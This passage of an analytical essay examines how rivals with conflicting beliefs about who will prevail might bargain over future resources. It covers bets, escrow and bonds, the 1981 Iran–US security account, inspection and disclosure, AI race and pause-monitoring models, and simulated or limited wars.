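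A deal can pass the test even if the parties disagree. Agnes thinks her start-up has a 90% chance of success but can't bear the risk of funding it alone. Barry, an investor who doesn't mind risk, puts the chance at 30% and provides $1 million in return for half the profit, which would be $10 million if the company succeeds. They would both want this deal if they shared Agnes's belief, so its appeal doesn't depend on their disagreement.

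Whether A and B's contingent deal passes depends on the alternative. It is a pure bet compared with an even split, because no shared belief would make both of them prefer it. But it is insurance compared with the no-deal gamble. If A and B both thought the odds were even, they would value the deal at about 2,180 units and the gamble at 100. Gayer, Gilboa and colleagues (2014), in *Pareto Efficiency with Different Beliefs*, propose a stricter test, in which everyone must gain by each party's beliefs. The deal also passes this test against the gamble. By A's beliefs, it raises the value of B's prospects from less than 2 units to about 580, and the same holds for A by B's beliefs. Since A and B both refuse an even split, the gamble is the more relevant comparison, and the objection is much weaker than it first seems.

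Brunnermeier and colleagues go further and disregard what each side prefers given its own beliefs. They ask whether one arrangement is better than another under every reasonable belief, which usually means each party's beliefs and every weighted average of them. If an observer adds up A's and B's logarithmic utilities, the total is the same whichever side prevails, so the observer doesn't need to know the odds.

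| Arrangement | Sum of the two sides' utilities |
|---|---|
| Even split | 7.40 |
| Winner keeps 65% | 7.36 |
| Winner keeps 95% | 6.68 |
| No deal | 4.00 |

By this standard, an even split is the best of the four, even though both sides would reject it. Brunnermeier and colleagues accept that their approach is paternalistic, and intend it for cases where the observer knows that some beliefs are distorted. That may be a fair assumption about movements that overrate themselves, but not about rational sides with different priors. Their method also gives no verdict in some cases. For example, if Bob thinks that the pillow contains poison and that destroying it would do more good than harm, the bet is wasteful by Joe's beliefs but useful by Bob's.

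The test that Gilboa and colleagues propose has a different weakness, which is that it allows any shared belief, even one that none of the parties finds plausible, because people who disagree may all be wrong. A bet could therefore pass if its terms also promised everyone great benefits in an outcome they all considered impossible. Gilboa and colleagues acknowledge that the outcomes included in the test must be chosen carefully. Gilboa and Samuelson later argued in *No-betting Pareto under ambiguity* that the test may also be too narrow for people who don't assign exact probabilities. People trying to forecast which values will control the future could easily be in that group.

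### Replies in defence of betting

Duffie (2014), in *Challenges to a Policy Treatment of Speculative Trading Motivated by Differences in Beliefs*, asks why society should stop two willing people from betting if nobody else bears the cost, and what justifies treating beliefs differently from the other things that determine how much risk people want to take. Gilboa and colleagues answer that people can ask experts about probabilities but not about which fruit they like. This won't persuade someone who thinks that probabilities merely describe how a person chooses, since on that view a difference in beliefs is no more a mistake than a difference in tastes.

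Duffie's third question is how regulators could tell bets from other trades. An article from the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2015) describes the worry that regulators would have to work out traders' motives, and that the delay would make it harder for people to manage their risks. The problem is worse for A and B, because their deal is both insurance and a bet. If an outsider removed the bet by insisting on fixed shares, the two sides would go back to the gamble and lose the insurance as well.

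*Regulation based on differences in beliefs* offers a formal version of this reply, proving that a regulator who meets three conditions must allow everything. First, the regulator allows trades between people with identical beliefs. Second, if the regulator allows several unrelated trades of this kind separately, it also allows them together. Third, if it allows two unrelated trades together, it also allows each on its own. Someone who wants to restrict betting therefore has to reject at least one condition. The third seems the easiest to reject, since a trade might be harmless insurance in combination with another and a bet on its own.

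An agreement to refuse a deal can be spurious too. The obituary *Philippe Mongin* illustrates spurious unanimity with two sides that agree to go to war because each is confident of winning. If A and B turn down an even split because each is 95% sure of victory, their reasons for preferring the gamble contradict each other, so their shared preference for it deserves no more respect than a shared preference for a bet.

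Duffie's first question also assumes that the bet harms nobody else, which is unlikely here. Forethought argues that someone who is unsure which values are right should prefer a future shared between several value systems, partly because they could trade with each other. A deal that leaves the loser 28 of 10,000 units does very little to share the future. The leaders who made the bet would also be staking resources that matter to their supporters and to people not yet born. Gilboa and colleagues think the case for restricting bets is strongest when institutions manage other people's money, because someone can think people should be free to bet on their own beliefs without letting a pension fund do it for them.

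## Paying in advance and holding stakes in escrow

A and B can agree on a bet and still end up in the contest, because the winner of the contest may refuse to pay. Escrow is meant to prevent this. Each side gives its stake to a third party before anyone knows the result, and the third party later hands the stakes to the winner of the bet. Payment then doesn't depend on whether the side that owes it is still willing to pay.

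In the earlier bet on a technical milestone, the winner values continuing the contest at about 1,000 units more than its share under the deal, so it would rather break the deal. If it had deposited about 1,100 units that it would lose by doing so, it would do better to keep the deal.

A deposit can also be evidence that A believes its predictions about itself. A can post a bond that it forfeits if those predictions turn out to be wrong, or B can offer A several stakes of different sizes and see which it picks.

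### A menu of stakes

Suppose A claims to be very likely to prevail, and B suspects that A is exaggerating to get a larger share. B offers A a choice of three divisions of the 10,000 units, and B gets whatever A does not. If A has logarithmic utility, its choice depends on its private estimate p_A as follows.

| Offer | A gets if A prevails | A gets if B prevails | A chooses it if p_A is |
|---|---|---|---|
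| No stake | 5,000 | 5,000 | below 55% |
| Small stake | 6,000 | 4,000 | 55% to 83% |
| Large stake | 8,000 | 1,000 | 83% to 97% |

If A puts its chance above 97%, it prefers the no-deal gamble to all three. If A privately puts its chance at 60%, it values the large stake at only about 3,480 units, compared with about 6,500 at 90%, so it won't choose that stake merely to look strong.

B learns what A believes, which may not be true. A makes the same choice whether its 90% confidence comes from good evidence or self-serving bias, so B can use the menu to detect a bluff but not a bias. To infer A's confidence from its choice, B also needs to know how A feels about risk. With square-root utility, A would choose the large stake at about 73%, and from about 74% it would refuse all three offers.

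B prefers A to take the large stake as long as B thinks its own chance of prevailing is above 61%, because B then expects to collect 9,000 units. If A's choice persuades B that its chance is lower than that, B will wish it had offered only the even split.

The menu works only if someone secures the payments. Suppose A plans to keep everything if it prevails but expects B to honor the deal. A then cares only about what it gets when B prevails, so it takes the fixed 5,000 units however confident it is. B could wrongly conclude from this choice that A has only modest confidence and will honor the deal.

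### How large a bond would have to be

A bond does less for value systems with linear utility. Suppose, as in the example of a strong or weak B, that a strong B has a 70% chance of prevailing and needs 6,500 units to settle, while a weak B has a 30% chance and would get 2,500 if it admitted its weakness. B can claim to be strong if it posts a bond, which it forfeits if it misses a milestone that a strong B reaches 70% of the time and a weak B 30%. Let x be the share that goes with the claim and f the bond. A strong B will make the claim, and a weak B won't, only if

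x − 0.3f ≥ 6,500 and x − 0.7f ≤ 2,500

Subtracting one from the other gives 0.4f ≥ 4,000, so the bond has to be at least 10,000 units, as much as the whole prize, but each side in Forethought's example has only 10 units today.

The same difficulty affects bonds for good behaviour. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) discusses how the United States could reassure other countries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. One method, which political scientists call tying hands, is to arrange a penalty that the country pays only if it breaks its promise. Patell and Guest think a large power shift weakens this method, because a sum that looks enormous today may be trivial to a country whose economy AI has transformed. An aggressive government could pretend to be restrained until it was strong enough, then break its promise and pay the penalty. A government may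 also change its mind or lose office, so its willingness to post a bond now is weak evidence of how it or its successors will act later.

But they point out that rivals who are unsure whether total dominance is possible, or whether it would last, may need much less reassurance. A penalty too small to deter rivals who are sure they will win might deter those who only think they are ahead.

### Wealth that does not exist yet

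The main limit, as Forethought puts it, is that "escrow can't hold wealth you don't have yet." A and B are bargaining over 10,000 units but have only 20 between them, so a custodian who held everything they own could cover 0.2% of that amount.

How much this matters depends on how people will come to own the new resources. If a government auctions the stars, as the United States auctioned the radio spectrum, people can buy them with present wealth. Two people could each put the same sum in escrow, and the winner could then buy twice as many stars as with their own stake alone. But if a government gives every citizen an equal claim to the stars, those claims may be worth far more than anything anyone owned before. People betting on that scale would have to pledge future income, and Forethought doubts that courts in common-law countries would enforce a promise to hand over income from a distribution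 that nobody has yet confirmed.

A and B fit neither case well, because the side that prevails takes the resources by power. A small deposit could still be useful to them as insurance. Suppose each puts 5 of its 10 units in escrow for whoever loses, and that this does not change who prevails. The loser then has 11 units instead of 1. At even odds and with logarithmic utility, the value of the gamble rises from 100 units to about 330 for each side. This slightly reduces their need for a full deal, so each will accept an even split only if it estimates its own chance of prevailing at no more than about 90%, instead of 92%. With linear utility, the deposits make almost no difference.

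All of this assumes the custodian can keep the deposit from the winner. A bank can protect money from a customer because a state protects the bank, but a side that controls nearly everything could seize the deposit or force the custodian to give it up. Forethought suggests that two great powers could jointly build their own enforcer, a military force controlled by AI systems bound to uphold the deal. It acknowledges that an enforcer strong enough to be credible has always been worth capturing, and hopes the powers could make the AI systems tamper-proof and check their motives. The powers would have to finish building the enforcer before either was strong enough to do without it.

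### Paying first

Sometimes one side can pay at once, so that nobody has to hold its stake. The economist Bryan Caplan made such a bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who fears that AI will end the world. Yudkowsky could not collect winnings after the end of the world, so Caplan, who expects money still to be useful in 2030, paid first. Under the terms Caplan (2017) published, Yudkowsky received $100 in 2017 and owes $200, adjusted for inflation, if uncontrolled AI has not ended the world before 1 January 2030. Caplan wins if there are still biological humans on the Earth's surface.

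In *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, Caplan sums up the method as "The optimist prepays the pessimist." He has since paid Greg Colbourn $250 on the same terms. *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us* describes a larger bet, in which Colbourn receives €10,000 in advance and owes €20,000, adjusted for inflation, if he or any of his heirs are alive at the end of 2027.

These bets are weaker evidence of the bettors' beliefs than they seem. Doubling money in 13 years takes a real return of about 5.5% a year, and Caplan regarded the bet mainly as a wager that interest rates would stay below that. If he could safely have earned 2%, the bet was worthwhile if he had at least a 65% chance of being repaid. One reader asked how it differed from a loan, and another pointed out that Yudkowsky might default. Yudkowsky commented that the bet did not necessarily express a firm view. He had lost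 two large bets the year before and hoped Caplan's winning streak would help the world survive.

Advance payment protects only one of the two sides. If A pays B now and B promises to repay much more if B prevails, B has its money even if A prevails. But if B prevails, A has to rely on B's goodwill to be repaid, and A and B were trying to avoid depending on the winner's goodwill. Yudkowsky's debt, by contrast, falls due in a world that still has courts and reputations. A and B can't protect both sides by each paying in advance, because two equal payments cancel out.

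B must also receive something that A can't later take back. A could take back money in the bank, but some goods can't be taken back once someone has enjoyed them. If Tomasik's animal welfarists spent an advance payment on preventing suffering this year, the deep ecologists could not undo that if they prevailed later. People who care about what happens now can therefore accept advance payment more easily than those who care mainly about the distant future, though 10 units will not buy much of what either group wants.

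### The Iranian security account

Iran and the United States used escrow successfully in 1981, although they deeply distrusted each other. Iran was holding 52 Americans, and the United States had frozen billions of dollars of Iranian assets. Algeria acted as intermediary, and its *Declaration of the Government of the Democratic and Popular Republic of Algeria* (1981) set out the settlement.

The first part was a simple exchange in which neither side had to act first and trust the other to follow. The United States moved about $8 billion of Iran's assets into escrow, and Algeria was to release them once it certified that the 52 Americans had left Iran. Until then, either government could withdraw on 72 hours' notice, and if the Americans had still not left, the assets would go back to the United States.

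The second part had to last much longer. The settlement sent claims against Iran by American companies and individuals to a new tribunal in The Hague. Each government chose a third of the tribunal's members, and those members chose the rest. To guarantee payment, $1 billion of the Iranian money was put into a security account at a Dutch bank, in the name of Algeria's central bank. Iran had to top up the account whenever it fell below $500 million, and would get back whatever remained after the last award. Al-Monitor (2016) reported that the tribunal had worked on some 4,700 claims and had ordered Iran to pay Americans more than $2.5 billion.

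Iran topped up the account for years and then stopped. According to the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal's *Decision No. DEC 130-A28-FT* (2000), the balance had fallen to about $254 million in November 1992 and had stayed below $500 million since. Iran argued that the remaining private claims totaled at most $62 million before interest, and pledged to add money if an award required it. The tribunal found Iran in breach but did not order it to pay, saying it expected Iran to comply.

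Iran did not top up the account. In *Decision No. DEC 132-A33-FT* (2004), the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal formally asked Iran to do so, but conceded that it could not enforce its own decisions. The tribunal also refused to suspend Iran's claims against the United States as a penalty. Iran said that by then it had paid every award to American nationals.

The money already in the account worked as a guarantee. It existed before the deal and the United States controlled it, so Iran gave up nothing it could have spent and got billions of dollars back in return. Neither government could empty the account alone. Iran's promise to deposit more later had no such backing, and Iran broke it when it no longer saw the need. A and B are in a much worse position, because nearly everything they want to guarantee is like those later deposits. The stakes in 1981 were also modest, and neither Iran nor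 the United States was about to become strong enough to ignore the Netherlands, Algeria and every foreign court where a claimant might try to enforce an award.

### Arbiters, stages and shared prizes

A custodian needs to know when to pay. Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* describes neutral AI arbiters that would read a contract, take evidence from each side in private, give their reasons, and release money from escrow automatically, with appeals going to humans. Forethought thinks current systems can do basic versions of much of this, but it's unclear how they should handle conflicting evidence about real-world events, and nobody can yet verify their neutrality well enough for high stakes.

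Such an arbiter could settle whether A has reached a milestone, but it would not change p_A or p_B. An AI mediator might do more, since it could hear each side's secrets without passing them on and look for a division that both would accept. As with any mediator, A and B would still sometimes gain by lying to it.

Releasing resources in stages makes less depend on any one forecast. Forethought imagines two powers that grow in proportion to each other and retaliate against small violations. This requires that each can observe the other, both are patient, and no single violation is decisive. Suppose the 10,000 units arrive in ten equal lots and each side gets 500 from each lot. With linear values, a side that seizes the other's 500 loses 500 from every later lot if cooperation then ends, so cheating early leaves it worse off. But each side will want to seize the last lot. Once both expect that,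 neither has a reason to cooperate on the ninth, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier lot, back to the first.

A custodian could stop this by holding back a little over 500 units of each side's earlier receipts until the two have shared the last lot. The deposit would grow with the wealth, which partly avoids the problem that future wealth does not exist yet. A and B would no longer need to agree on who would eventually prevail, only that neither could break away before the next stage. But if A privately expects a sudden breakthrough, it can take part in the early stages and leave when the breakthrough comes.

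Prize-sharing goes further and makes it matter less who wins. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models two risk-neutral powers racing to deploy an AI system that might ruin them both. Ruin costs each power the same whoever deploys first, so the fear of it gives neither a reason to let the other go first. Let π be the chance that the system is safe, I the cost of deploying it and D the cost of ruin to each power. The powers wait as long as would be best for the two together if the loser of the race receives at least the share

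S* = (1 − π)D / (I + 2(1 − π)D)

With a 90% chance of safety, a deployment cost of 1 and a loss of 100 from ruin, the loser must get a share of about 48%. The leader then waits until the system is worth about 23 instead of about 1.1. As the loss from ruin rises, the required share approaches half.

With equal shares, what each side expects to receive doesn't depend on its estimate of its chances, so the disagreement does no harm once the deal is in force. But a side with linear values that is confident of prevailing may refuse half. The risk of ruin gives it a reason to accept only if a deal makes ruin less likely.

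Tan's shared prize would also depend on the winner's honesty, because it would come from a treaty under which the winner pays afterwards. Tan proposes that developers post capital in escrow before deployment and forfeit it if they deploy without a safety certificate. The uncertified deployment itself has to trigger the forfeit, because after a catastrophe there may be nobody left to collect. For full cover, the deposit would have to be twice the cost of global ruin, which Tan accepts is impossible, and a developer might willingly lose a smaller sum for total dominance.

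## Verification and trial contests

A side that stakes something on its own success shows that it is confident, but the other side has to see the evidence to judge whether that confidence is justified. Inspectors could count A's computer chips, test its AI systems or interview its staff. Whether inspection brings p_A and p_B closer together depends mostly on why they differed.

### What inspection can change

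Suppose A and B each put their own chance of prevailing at 80%. If their values are linear, they want 16,000 units between them, but there are only 10,000.

The two sides may have started from even odds and then learned different things. For example, A has made a secret advance that was four times as likely if A will prevail as if B will, and B has an equally strong secret in its own favor. Each secret alone justifies odds of 4 to 1 for the side that holds it. If the two sides show each other everything, and the secrets are independent, the evidence cancels out and both return to 50%. Their combined demands then fall to exactly 10,000 units. With square-root utility, a shortfall of 2,864 units becomes a surplus of 4,900.

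When two sides share secrets, their estimates of who will win don't always meet in the middle. If A's advance would make B's secret useless, both may conclude that A is almost certain to win. They would still agree on the odds, but with the outcome nearly certain, a deal may no longer provide the insurance that made it attractive.

Now suppose there are no secrets, and each side simply started with odds of 4:1 in its own favour. Inspectors then find evidence that both sides consider three times as likely if A will prevail as if B will. By Bayes' rule, each side multiplies its odds on A by three. A's odds on itself rise from 4:1 to 12:1, or 92%. B's odds on A rise from 1:4 to 3:4, so B still gives itself a 57% chance. The two sides' estimates of their own chances now add up to 1.49 instead of 1.6, and with linear values they still want about 14,950 units between them.

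Both sides multiply their odds by the same number, so A's odds on itself remain 16 times as high as B's odds on A, whatever the inspectors find. Their estimates come within five percentage points of each other only if the evidence is about 70 times as likely under one outcome as under the other. At that point, the side the evidence counts against gives itself only about a 5% chance. Inspection can therefore end this kind of disagreement only by showing that one side is very likely to win.

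For risk-averse rivals, the same evidence can even make a deal less valuable. With logarithmic utility, the surplus from a deal was 6,830 units when A and B each put their own chance of winning at 80%. After the inspection, A needed about 4,920 units to accept a deal and B needed about 190, so the surplus fell to about 4,880 even though they disagreed less than before.

Inspection works better if the two sides disagree about something measurable, such as how many chips each has, and agree on how chips affect the odds of winning. But they may disagree about that too. Fey and Ramsay's results on bargaining assume a common prior and an agreed formula for calculating each side's chance of winning from both sides' strength. Clifton points out that without these it isn't clear how bargaining would proceed, and that trying to settle them could start a regress of further bargaining. A and B could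 ask a third party to estimate the odds from public data, but they would have to agree on whom to ask.

### When a side will show its evidence

Perhaps only strong sides would welcome inspectors. According to an argument that the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom developed separately in 1981, their willingness can be enough to reveal how strong every side is.

Suppose B's chance of prevailing is 30%, 50% or 70%, all equally likely as far as A knows. B can prove its true chance but can't fake the proof, and the two sides divide the 10,000 units in proportion to their chances. If B proves nothing, A assumes the average and offers 5,000 units. If B's chance is 70%, it does better to prove this and get 7,000. A can then infer from B's silence that its chance is 30% or 50%, so A offers only 4,000. If B's chance is 50%, it now does better to prove this and get 5,000. B has no reason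 to offer proof only if its chance is 30%, so A can infer that chance from B's silence. Economists call this process unravelling.

Unravelling depends on A knowing that B has proof to offer. If B's own leaders might be unable to measure its strength, B's silence is weaker evidence that it is weak. Unravelling also fails if revealing the proof weakens B. Suppose a strong B owes its 70% chance to a training method that A could copy, which would reduce B's chance to 45%. If B reveals the method, A will offer 4,500 units. If B keeps it secret, A will offer 5,000. With linear values, B values the contest at 7,000, so its best option is to refuse and compete. With logarithmic utility, the same B would accept anything over 631 units and would not need to prove its strength.

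Anthony DiGiovanni and Jesse Clifton proposed a remedy for parties that can make commitments the other side can check, as computer programs might. Under their proposal, B would reveal the method only if A had already bound itself to give B 7,000 units once the method proved genuine. An ordinary promise would not be enough, because after learning the method A would value the contest at 5,500 units and the deal at only 3,000. They proved that, under certain conditions, such conditional disclosure lets parties with private information reach efficient agreements without a mediator.

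Their proposal builds on games in which each player submits a program that can read the other's code. Clifton illustrates a weakness of such arrangements with two robots that must each press a button. Each can read the other's program, but it cannot be sure which button the other will press unless it can also verify that the program controls the other's hand. Verification would be much harder between governments, which have no code to show. Conditional disclosure also helps only with private information, not with different priors.

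### Transparency and security

The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman think that arms control is rare mainly because inspections can reveal too much. Katzke and Futerman (2024) summarise their argument in *The Manhattan Trap*. Inspectors must see enough to be sure that a state is keeping an agreement, but not so much that they endanger the state. An inspector who checks that an army doesn't have one kind of weapon may learn which kinds it does have. If no level of inspection is both informative enough and safe enough, the state may prefer to pay for an arms race.

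Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that this trade-off is easiest to manage when a technology's military uses are easy to tell from its civilian ones and the technology is not closely integrated into the rest of the economy. Katzke and Futerman conclude that controlling AI in general is unlikely to work, but that controlling a project to build superintelligence might. Such a project would need enormous data centres that satellites can see, and a state could keep them separate from the computers its army uses. They acknowledge that controlling the project would be harder if developers could spread training across many sites or needed far less computing power.

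A and B need more intrusive inspections than most arms control agreements require. An inspector can confirm that A isn't training a forbidden system without learning how good A's researchers are. To estimate p_A, the inspector has to learn how good they are, as well as A's plans and weak points. Evidence that outsiders can see more easily is also easier to stage. For example, the Soviet Union reportedly flew the same aircraft past a parade more than once to make its air force look larger.

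Special hardware might limit what inspectors learn. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, discuss adding a security processor to AI chips so that the chips' owners could prove particular claims about how they had used them. Two rival blocs could each build a processor to the same specification, and the device would lock if the processors gave different outputs. Neither bloc would have to trust the other's processor, but both would have to trust the casing that protects the comparison.

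Aarne and Petrie suggest testing a random sample of finished devices, perhaps one in a thousand. If someone had tampered with 1,000 devices, the sample would have a 63% chance of including at least one of those. But a thief might need only one compromised device to steal a powerful model, and the sample would miss it 999 times out of 1,000. Even if the hardware worked perfectly, it would show only how A used its chips, not how likely A is to prevail.

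### An outside look at Anthropic

In 2026, the AI developer Anthropic let METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI systems, study its progress but restricted what METR could publish. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the arrangement. METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at the company for eleven weeks. They examined internal data, held about fifteen interviews, and concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

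Readers outside the company cannot check most of the reasons for this conclusion. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic did this to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers", the trade-off that Coe and Vaynman describe. METR kept the right to say that Anthropic had redacted material and whether its own findings depended on that material.

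A and B could use a similar go-between to examine one side's secrets and give the other only a conclusion, although Anthropic was not negotiating over the future and METR did not estimate anyone's chance of prevailing. Using a go-between would protect the secrets and might bring the estimates closer together, provided that the other side trusted the go-between's judgement as well as its honesty.

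Judgement matters because full access still left METR very uncertain. It would not have been surprised if the true rate of progress were 1.3 or 3 times the old one. Over two years, those rates would produce 2.6 or 6 years of progress at the old pace. Bot Mutiny reports that the estimate from benchmark scores alone varied from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed them. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and Anthropic's researchers were also unsure how to interpret it. If A published a range like this, A could plan around the top and B around the bottom.

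Anthropic and METR also drew somewhat different conclusions from overlapping evidence. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low. But METR, which had read a private version of the report, thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

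### Races in which rivals can see each other

If A and B learn more about each other and still fail to agree, they may compete more dangerously than before. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager 2022) models a race between two states or firms. Chance determines how capable each is, and each then decides how much performance to sacrifice for safety. The better performer is more likely to win. If the winner sacrificed less for safety, a disaster that leaves both with nothing is more likely.

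The model covers three situations, in which the racers know neither side's capability, only their own, or both. Disaster is never more likely when they know neither than in the other two, because they can't tell whether cutting corners would help. Whether it is better for them to know both or only their own depends on how decisive a small lead is.

In an earlier model, Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman found that public knowledge of the racers' capabilities is usually more dangerous if the better performer always wins. Two racers who discover that they are exactly equal spend nothing on safety, and disaster is certain. The risk falls as the gap between them grows. Suppose capabilities range from 0 to 1.44 and losing a safe race is worth a tenth as much as winning it. A leader 0.45 ahead accepts a 50% risk of disaster if it wins, and one at least 0.9 ahead takes no risk.

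If luck matters more, public knowledge of capabilities becomes safer than private knowledge. In the main simulation, this happens once a performance lead of 0.1 gives less than about a 65% chance of winning. Racers who learn that they are far apart then take much more care, which outweighs the danger from those who learn that they are close. When capabilities are private, a weak racer doesn't know that it is far behind, so it keeps cutting corners.

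These racers have a common prior and cannot bargain, so the model doesn't show whether openness would help A and B reach a deal. But it suggests that two equal rivals would be safer disclosing their strength as part of a deal, if they can, than before one. Once they learn that they are equal, they can easily agree on a fair division, but if the talks fail, they may run the most dangerous race.

Tan expects the greatest danger at the end of a race. While monitoring shows that a rival is years from deploying its system, the leader has time to be careful. But once the slower side sees that its rival is nearly ready, it may deploy an unsafe system to avoid losing everything. Tan argues for this in prose and does not derive it from the model. Tan suggests combining monitoring with a shared prize, so that the slower side has less reason to panic.

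The slower side might also attack. Katzke and Futerman argue that China might tolerate an American project to build superintelligence if it thought it was likely to win the race itself. Mutual optimism would then help keep the peace, and an inspection that convinced China it was losing could end that peace. They don't recommend relying on China's optimism, since a race that close would leave no time for safety.

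Openness can also encourage threats. Clifton mentions the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and one might throw out the steering wheel to force the other to swerve. Throwing out the wheel makes sense only if the other driver can see it happen.

### How long inspection can protect a pause

Inspections also become less useful over time. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a leader and a follower who agree to pause AI development and watch each other for cheating. At the start, a follower that cheated would need 12 months to catch up with a leader that didn't. But both sides keep adding chips during the pause, so a secret programme that started later would progress faster. After one year the follower would need 8.6 months, and after two years only 5.7.

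The less time the leader has to respond, the more monitoring it takes to deter cheating. Let m be the average number of times per month that monitoring would expose a cheat, and w the number of months in which a response would still help. The chance of exposure in time is then 1 − e^(−mw). Cheating doesn't pay if

m ≥ ξ / w

where ξ measures how tempting it is. But neither side will pay more for monitoring than it gains from the pause, which limits m. With Gan's illustrative payoffs, ξ is 0.383 and m can be at most about 0.056, so the leader needs at least 6.9 months to respond. It has that long only for the first 18.9 months of the pause.

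If monitoring cost half as much, the pause could last 31.8 months. If it cost twice as much, the two sides could not agree to a pause at all. If both sides committed to the same safety research, the original limit would rise to 25.5 months. At the start of the pause, a 32% chance of exposure in time is enough to deter cheating, because exposure restarts a race that neither side wants. Gan's cost of monitoring covers only resources, so the pause would probably have to be shorter if monitoring also exposed military secrets.

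Gan also assumes that the shares of control the two sides expect from a race add up to one, which rules out mutual optimism. Relaxing this assumption makes a pause easier to keep. If each side expects 60% of control instead of 50%, and the other numbers stay the same, the response time needed falls from 6.9 months to about 3.2.

In Gan's model, a pause doesn't change either side's prospects, so an optimistic side gives up nothing by agreeing to one. It also has less to gain from cheating and more to lose in a catastrophe. But a division requires each side to give up part of what it expects to win. Two optimists may therefore be able to agree on a pause when they can't agree on a division, which would at least give them time to inspect each other.

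### Simulated and limited wars

A and B could also find out who is stronger through a trial. Clifton describes two countries with access to a war simulator that both trust. They run the simulation and give the disputed territory to the winner, so neither suffers the damage of a real war.

A and B would have to agree that the simulator is accurate, but they would not have to agree on the odds, which Powell's coin toss requires. If each thinks it has an 80% chance of winning the real contest, each will also expect an 80% chance of winning the simulated one. But the simulator would need both sides' secrets as inputs, and each side might enter false information. If the two have different priors about what wins wars, they may also disagree about how to build the simulator.

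A small real war would need no such inputs. For example, two AI systems could fight over 1% of the universe and bind themselves to let the result decide the rest. If losses are proportional to the stakes, each side would lose only 10 of the 10,000 units, instead of the 1,000 it would have lost in a full war.

How attractive this is depends on how well the trial predicts the full contest. As with the bet on a milestone, an unreliable trial makes a confident side less sure of winning. Suppose the side that would win the full contest has a chance r of winning the trial. A side that thinks it has a chance p of winning the full contest will then think its chance of winning the trial is lower by (1 − r)(2p − 1). If its values are linear, it will accept a winner-takes-all trial only if the trial saves it at least that share of the prize in contest costs. The next table shows the saving each side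 needs, and its last column shows the saving needed for an even split.

| Each side's estimate of its own chance | Trial 70% reliable | Trial 90% reliable | Trial 99% reliable | Even split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 6% | 2% | 0.2% | 10% |
| 80% | 18% | 6% | 0.6% | 30% |
| 95% | 27% | 9% | 0.9% | 45% |

Reliable trials can therefore work even for very optimistic rivals, as long as the full contest would use up resources. If it would use up none, only a perfect trial is good enough.

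It would be hard to run a reliable trial with few resources. If the outcome in 1% of the universe determines who gets all of it, both sides have reason to use everything they have, and the small war may consume nearly as many resources as the large one. A and B could limit the forces each may use, but the trial would then measure their skill and not the size of their forces, so it would predict the full contest less well.

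The loser must also accept the result. Suppose A and B each gave themselves 4 to 1 odds of winning, and A then wins a trial that is 90% reliable. A now puts its chance of winning a full contest at 97%, but B still puts its own at 31%. If B has linear values and expects nothing under the agreement, it would rather fight on unless the contest would cost it at least 31% of the prize. A non-binding trial would take fewer resources, but each side might hide its best methods. Even if neither side hid anything, A and B would still be too optimistic to agree on a division unless the full contest would cost them at least 28% of the prize between them.

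A side that expects to lose the trial has a reason to refuse it. If B is weak but A thinks B may be strong, a trial could deprive B of most of what it would get by bargaining. A might take B's refusal as a sign of weakness, by the same reasoning as in unravelling. But a strong B might also refuse, because the trial would reveal the methods that make it strong.

B might also expect to do better in the long run than in the trial. Suppose B is a young movement that gives itself a 70% chance of prevailing eventually but only a 30% chance of winning a trial held this year. With linear values, it would give up an expected 7,000 units for an expected 3,000 by agreeing to the trial. If the two sides postponed the trial until B had grown, A might refuse for the same reason. Private information and different priors can therefore prevent a trial just as they prevent a division.

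Rivals often test each other without any agreement, by escalating a crisis until one of them backs down. Sorokin and Winter (2026), in *Informational Effects in Conflict Escalation*, model a crisis in which disaster may strike at any moment until one side concedes. Conceding is worth 1, prevailing is worth 1 plus some benefit, and disaster is worth 0. They study what happens when the two sides privately learn more about how much they would benefit from prevailing, rather than how likely they are to prevail.

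If the two sides are alike, peace is more likely when each knows its own benefit. Suppose each side's benefit is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. If neither side knows more than the average, one of them concedes in time in about 80% of cases. If each knows its own benefit exactly, this rises to 87%, because a side with little to gain gives up early. When only one side learns a little more, the improvement is about half as large, and if the sides were unequal to begin with, the extra knowledge can make disaster more likely.

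Higher stakes make it less likely that someone concedes in time. If the benefit can be anything from 0 to 2, the chance falls from 87% to 79%. It would be only about 1 in 5,000 per crisis if A and B had linear values and faced the stakes of the no-deal gamble, and a disaster would leave both with nothing.
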